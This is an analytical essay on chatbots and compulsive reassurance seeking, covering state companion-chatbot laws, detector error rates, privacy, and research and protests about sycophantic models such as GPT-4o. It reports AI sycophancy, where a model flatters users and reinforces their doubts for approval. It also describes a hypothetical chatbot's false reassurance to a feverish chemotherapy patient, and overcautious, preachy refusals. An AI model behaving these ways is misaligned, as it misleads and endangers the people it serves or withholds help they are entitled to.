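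All three laws also oblige companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

Whether these laws cover general-purpose chatbots depends on the state. California's SB 243 exempts chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical help. ChatGPT has many other uses, so the exemption doesn't seem to apply to it, and Gluck thinks the California and Washington definitions may include multipurpose assistants. Oregon's definition is narrower because it requires a chatbot to have all three listed features. A chatbot that answers questions about potholes and never raises an emotional topic itself may fall outside the law.

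The driver gains little from the laws in any of these states. He is an adult, so neither California nor Oregon entitles him to a break reminder. Notices that a chatbot is not human are meant to prevent deception, but he already knows he is talking to a machine, and his doubt about the bump doesn't depend on who answers. The notices might even make asking easier. Parsons and colleagues found that people took their worries online when they felt ashamed, so a reminder that no human is on the other end could come as a relief.

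Ashton, the invented 17-year-old, photographs marks on his skin and uploads them to a chatbot. If he lived in California and the company knew his age, it would have to remind him every three hours during "continuing" interactions to take a break. Gluck points out that the law is unclear about how long a pause must last to restart the three hours. If ten minutes is enough, Ashton could upload a photograph every 15 minutes all day and never get a reminder. Otherwise, he would get one every three hours, probably between two photographs.

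California's SB 243 lets people injured by a violation sue for the greater of their losses or $1,000 per violation, but it has no provision on worry, reassurance or compulsive use. A company whose chatbot gave Ashton forty sensible answers about the same mole would have complied with the law as long as it showed the required notices.

Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) comes closer, listing emotional dependency and the reinforcement of "harmful ideation" among the dangers to minors. It bans prompting minors to return for emotional support, so a companion chatbot might well breach it by ending an answer to a worried teenager with an invitation to come back whenever she felt anxious. But the law doesn't limit how often the chatbot may answer her if she comes back unprompted. Oregon bans variable rewards that reinforce behaviour or maximise engagement.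 A court would probably not apply that ban to an honest answer about a mole, even if such answers bring relief only now and then.

The provision most relevant to repetition is in Oregon's law and concerns suicide. If a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after being given a crisis line number, the company's procedure will have to provide for further intervention based on clinical best practice. Gluck notes that the law doesn't define that intervention. It does at least provide for a different response when the user repeats the same message. Lawmakers could write a similar duty for reassurance seeking, but clinicians would first have to establish which response works.

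## What interruption costs

A reply that helps someone out of a loop of negative thinking can hurt someone who was never in one. It can also take away something that people in a loop value, and it may lead some users to leave. The overall harm depends largely on how often a chatbot mistakes an ordinary worry for a loop.

### How many flags would be wrong

Suppose 10,000 people each have one conversation about a worry, and 3% of them are in a loop, which gives 300 loops and 9,700 ordinary worries. Suppose also that a detector flags 80% of the loops (its sensitivity) and leaves 95% of the ordinary worries unflagged (its specificity). It would flag 240 loops (0.80 × 300) and 485 ordinary worries (0.05 × 9,700), so only about a third of its flags would be correct.

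The detector could instead wait until the user repeats the same doubt for the third time. Many people ask again because the first answer was unclear, but few of them keep asking after that. Suppose waiting raises specificity to 99% but lowers sensitivity to 60%, because some people in a loop switch to another chatbot before the third repeat.

| | Flag early | Wait for the third repeat |
|---|---|---|
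| Loops flagged | 240 | 180 |
| Ordinary worries flagged | 485 | 97 |
| Share of flags that are right | 33% | 65% |
| Loops missed | 60 | 120 |

About two thirds of the flags are now correct. But the detector misses twice as many loops as before, and the 180 people whose loops it does catch have received more answers by then.

Waiting spares 388 people a false alarm but misses 60 more loops. It is therefore the better rule unless a missed loop does more than about six and a half times as much harm as a false alarm (388 ÷ 60). How the two harms compare depends on what the chatbot does after a flag. A tentative remark harms an ordinary worrier much less than a refusal to answer, which is why the chatbot stops answering only at the last of the graded replies.

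The early detector's accuracy also depends heavily on the assumption that 3% of conversations are loops. If only 1% were, about one in seven of the conversations it flagged would be loops. If 10% were, nearly two in three would be. It could therefore work well in an app for people with OCD, where loops are probably more common, but badly in ChatGPT.

### When the fear is justified

A person can be in a loop of reassurance seeking and still have good reason to be afraid. *Patient-initiated conversational AI between appointments in breast cancer care* (Sidiropoulou, da Ponte and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical patient, a composite created for teaching. She is 56, finished treatment for early breast cancer 18 months ago and has no sign of disease. Several times a day she asks a chatbot, "This pain doesn't mean the cancer is back, does it?" She rewords the question until she gets a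 reassuring reply, but the relief soon fades.

She shows nearly every sign of a loop. But breast cancer does sometimes return, and new pain can be a symptom. If the chatbot treats her question as anxiety every time, it may do the same when the pain is different. It can't examine her, so it can't determine whether the cancer has returned.

The chatbot could ask whether the pain has changed since her doctors last heard about it, but asking this several times a day would give her one more thing to check. It would be better for her and her doctors to agree once on a list of changes that are a reason to ring them. The chatbot can then refer to that list without assessing the pain itself.

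Continuing to answer can also be dangerous. In another of the composite scenarios, a woman has a temperature of 38.1 °C ten days after her first round of chemotherapy and doesn't want to go to hospital at night. A chatbot advises fluids, rest and something for the fever without asking about her treatment. Eighteen hours later she arrives at hospital with a bloodstream infection and dangerously low blood pressure. In a third scenario, a chatbot helps a breathless patient note her symptoms and directs her to the cancer helpline without suggesting a cause, and she rings within the hour.

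Sidiropoulou and colleagues stress that the two possible errors are unequal. An unnecessary visit takes time and money and causes some anxiety, whereas false reassurance can let an emergency get worse. Mistaken interruptions carry a similar risk. If a chatbot told a patient to leave her doubt until morning and an infection went untreated as a result, the harm would outweigh that of a great many loops, so the ratio of six and a half shouldn't guide decisions where health is at stake.

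Real dangers may also be more common among the conversations a detector wrongly flags than among worries in general, because a persistent symptom gives people a reason to keep asking. The same problem can arise outside medicine. If a woman asks every evening whether her partner's messages sound threatening, a detector might flag her for returning to the same subject, and a remark about reassurance seeking could persuade her to ignore a growing danger. The chatbot should treat each new message from her partner as new information.

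### Shame and the loss of support

The father who has unwanted images of hurting his baby may have told nobody but the chatbot. If it stops answering him, he may conclude that he has said something unforgivable. A parent who has good reason to ask about a fever may feel patronised by a gentle remark about anxiety. When OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire several older models, it also promised to reduce unnecessary refusals and "overly cautious or preachy responses". Replies meant to interrupt a loop could easily become preachy too.

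For some users, a chatbot is the main source of support. *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of LGBTQ+ people's views on asking chatbots for personal advice, found that some participants valued agreeable replies, often because they had no comparable support from people. One transgender participant said that looking for affirmation elsewhere was slow and disheartening, and that some of what turns up is transphobic, even within the LGBTQ community. Another participant objected that a chatbot tells people what they want to hear and never questions their patterns of behaviour. Both may be right, but people without a trusted friend can't follow advice to talk to one.

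In another of the cancer scenarios, a 47-year-old woman with advanced breast cancer feels that she is a burden to her family. She talks to a chatbot every night and sometimes tells it that she doesn't know whether going on is worth it. She hasn't told her oncologist about these thoughts. A detector could classify this as rumination, since she returns to the same thoughts and reaches no decision. If the chatbot then declined to discuss them, she would lose what she calls the only place where she can say everything, and the chatbot could no longer help her tell someone who can act. It should keep talking to her, as it should in any conversation where a life may be at risk.

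### Where the question goes next

A user who dislikes a reply that interrupts the loop can open another chatbot within seconds. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly to three unlabelled chatbots, one that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% picked the agreeable one. This suggests that many people who compare chatbots will settle on one that interrupts less, although the participants weren't seeking reassurance about an obsession.

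Others will go back to asking their relatives for reassurance. This is not always worse, since the driver's sister could help with his treatment. But she had been getting some peace while he asked the chatbot, and now she has to answer him at midnight. The company's records would show that he had stopped asking the chatbot, but not whether he had recovered, gone back to his sister or switched to a competitor.

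His doctor might not notice the change either. Sidiropoulou and colleagues cite a survey of 400 cancer patients and caregivers in which 24% had used generative AI for information about cancer, and 69% of those users hadn't told a physician. A doctor who doesn't know that a patient was asking a chatbot questions won't ask where he takes them now.

### The privacy cost of remembering worries

The company has to keep some record of a doubt to recognise it when it returns in a new chat. Worries are among the most private things people type. Sidiropoulou and colleagues note that questions to chatbots may reveal test results, genetic risks, sexual and reproductive matters and mental illness. European law gives special protection to health and genetic data, but the duties depend on who holds the data and why.

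Even a short record could do damage, such as a note that the father has asked thirty times whether he might hurt his baby. A therapist would recognise a common obsession, and probably take the repeated questions as a sign of how much the thought horrifies him. A police officer or a lawyer in a custody dispute might take them as a sign that he is dangerous. People who understood this risk might stop confiding in the chatbot, and those most ashamed of their obsessions would have the most reason to stop.

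Sidiropoulou and colleagues advise clinicians to record the conclusion a patient drew from a chatbot and what the patient did next, rather than routinely collecting whole transcripts. A company could apply the same principle by storing a topic and a count instead of the messages, and deleting both after a day or two. That would be enough to detect the driver's forty questions, but not the woman who has gone over the same dinner once a week since spring. A record long enough to detect her pattern would also be a long-term history of her friendships. Users should at least be able to see such a record, delete it and turn off recording.

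### Comfort now or help to stop

Even with a perfect detector, people would still disagree about whether a chatbot should refuse to comfort an adult who asks for it. OpenAI's staff argued over a similar question in 2020, when the companion app Replika was using the company's technology. According to The New York Times, some employees thought it was risky to let emotionally vulnerable people rely on such an app, while others argued that adults should be allowed to do what they wanted.

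There are good reasons to comfort the driver. He is an adult, the answer he wants is true, and repeating it harms nobody else. He hasn't asked the chatbot for treatment. The theory that repeated answers prolong his doubt is plausible but largely untested, so a company that withholds them denies him comfort tonight for an uncertain benefit later, and it does the same to millions of people it has never met. Some users resent being overruled. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) quotes a ChatGPT user who compared OpenAI to a tyrannical parent who takes away a child's plate and says, "No, you don't know what you want. I know what you want!"

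Those who favour interruption can reply that the driver, at lunch the next day, wishes he had stopped after the first answer. A settled wish deserves more respect than an urge he regards as a symptom. He also still has the answer if the chatbot declines to repeat it, because he can scroll up and read it. And a chatbot that answers every time isn't neutral, because a company has trained it to reply in ways that people like in the moment.

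Research on what people want from AI gives some support to this distinction between present and considered wishes. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cautions that what people say they want may differ from what they prefer during a conversation. In one of the studies by Ibrahim and colleagues, people thinking about a personal problem said they wanted emotional support much more from someone close to them than from AI. But in the later study, those who chose the agreeable chatbot tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to.

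In a three-week experiment with 1,364 people, users of an agreeable chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social contacts than users of a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent as much time with other people. Probably few of them would have chosen this. But what people want on reflection isn't always wiser than what they want in the moment. Someone who is calm at lunch may underestimate how bad the night will be, and may agree to a limit because they think they should.

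### Consent given in advance

The driver himself could decide beforehand how the chatbot should treat him. Psychiatrists and ethicists call this a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. As his contract, the driver could save an instruction, while calm, telling the chatbot to answer any new fear only once.

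If he changes his mind at eleven o'clock at night, an agreement he can cancel at once gives him little protection, but one he can't cancel binds him even if the chatbot has misunderstood him. A sensible compromise is to let him cancel at any time but have the change take effect the next morning. New facts or signs of danger would override the agreement immediately. He could still use another product that night, so the agreement would depend on his willingness to keep it.

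Agreeing in advance to be interrupted helps only people who already know they have a problem. Hailey used ChatGPT for two years before she described her use as a problem. The chatbot would have to ask everyone else during the loop whether they want it to stop answering, and if they say no, the company should mostly respect that.

### What agreeable replies are worth to a company

A company whose chatbot interrupts loops risks lower ratings and less use. The best evidence comes from three experiments with 2,405 people in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). In two, participants imagined being in a dispute in which most Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds.

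Participants rated the agreeable replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the agreeable chatbot more and said they were about 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. Many called it "objective" or "fair", which fits the finding that lay raters often miss endorsement. But the agreeable replies made people more certain they were right and less willing to make amends. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had read agreeable replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

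These results don't directly show how users would react to a chatbot that interrupts a loop. The less agreeable chatbot told people that they had behaved badly, and there was no neutral version to compare it with, so participants may have rated it lower because of the criticism. A reply that interrupts a loop doesn't accuse the driver of anything, so he might mind it less. But he might mind it more, because he is frightened and wants an answer. Cheng and colleagues also measured whether people intended to return, not whether they did.

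However, participants in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) if anything slightly disliked a chatbot that was more sycophantic than an ordinary one. This suggests that companies have little to gain from making their models more agreeable than they already are. It doesn't show that they could make them less agreeable without losing users, because they may already have found the level users like best.

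### The update that users liked in tests

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and reinforced their negative emotions. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of a user made the problem worse.

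OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users. Four employees told The New York Times that these users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back daily. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and it released the update. Complaints began almost immediately. One user mockingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, and ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential".

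The tests therefore measured a real increase in how often people returned, but that increase was a poor guide to whether the update was good for them. The complaints also show that a company can lose goodwill once people notice how agreeable its chatbot is. Reassurance about a pothole is less likely to provoke complaints, because it is sensible and nobody would post it as a joke. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* also concluded that no single default could suit 500 million weekly users.

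### Protests over a colder model

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers. Lai analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion or something similar, and about 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show that some users felt strongly but not how common this was.

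Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, followed the protest until March 2026 and collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship. Only 2.3% of all posts with interpretable content were mainly about alternatives, such as moving to another company's model. Users who had already left had little reason to post, so this low share is weak evidence that unhappy users stay and complain.

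One episode in Wu's account closely resembles loop interruption. In September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a conversation about a sensitive or emotional subject, regardless of which model the user had chosen. About 8% of the posts were mainly about this general kind of change in the model's behaviour. Users could tell that the replies had changed but not always why. A company that interrupts loops should expect the same anger if it doesn't tell users what it is doing, and more if they never agreed to be interrupted.

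OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. By then, only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people. The company said it had made newer models warmer and let users adjust how warm they are.

### What nobody has measured about revenue

These experiments and protests show that people rate agreeable replies more highly, say they will return to them and sometimes do return, but they don't show how much money a company would lose by making its chatbot less agreeable. Cheng and colleagues infer that companies have little incentive to reduce sycophancy because it increases use. OpenAI also links use to income, expecting people who find ChatGPT helpful to subscribe. Wu cites an estimate that ChatGPT's mobile revenue rose by 22% on the day OpenAI announced GPT-4o in 2024, but GPT-4o was a new flagship model, so the figure can't show how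 much of the rise was due to its warmth.

The commercial pressure is easier to document. According to The New York Times, the head of ChatGPT told staff in October 2025 that the safer model wasn't connecting with users and that competition was fiercer than ever. A memo linked to the message set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. The driver counts as one daily user however often he asks, but if he recovers he may not open the app.

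Interrupting loops should still cost much less than making a model colder for everyone. In the worked example, the detector that is triggered by the third repeat changes the replies in 277 of 10,000 conversations about worries, and such conversations are a small part of chatbot use. The people affected may be unusually frequent users, so losing them could noticeably lower daily usage. But a subscriber who asks forty times pays the same fee as one who asks once, and the company pays for the computing power used by each extra answer. If the company earns money from advertising instead, the extra visits could be profitable. A company could measure the effect on subscriptions by giving loop-interrupting replies to a random half of the users it flags and comparing how many in each half are still paying six months later.
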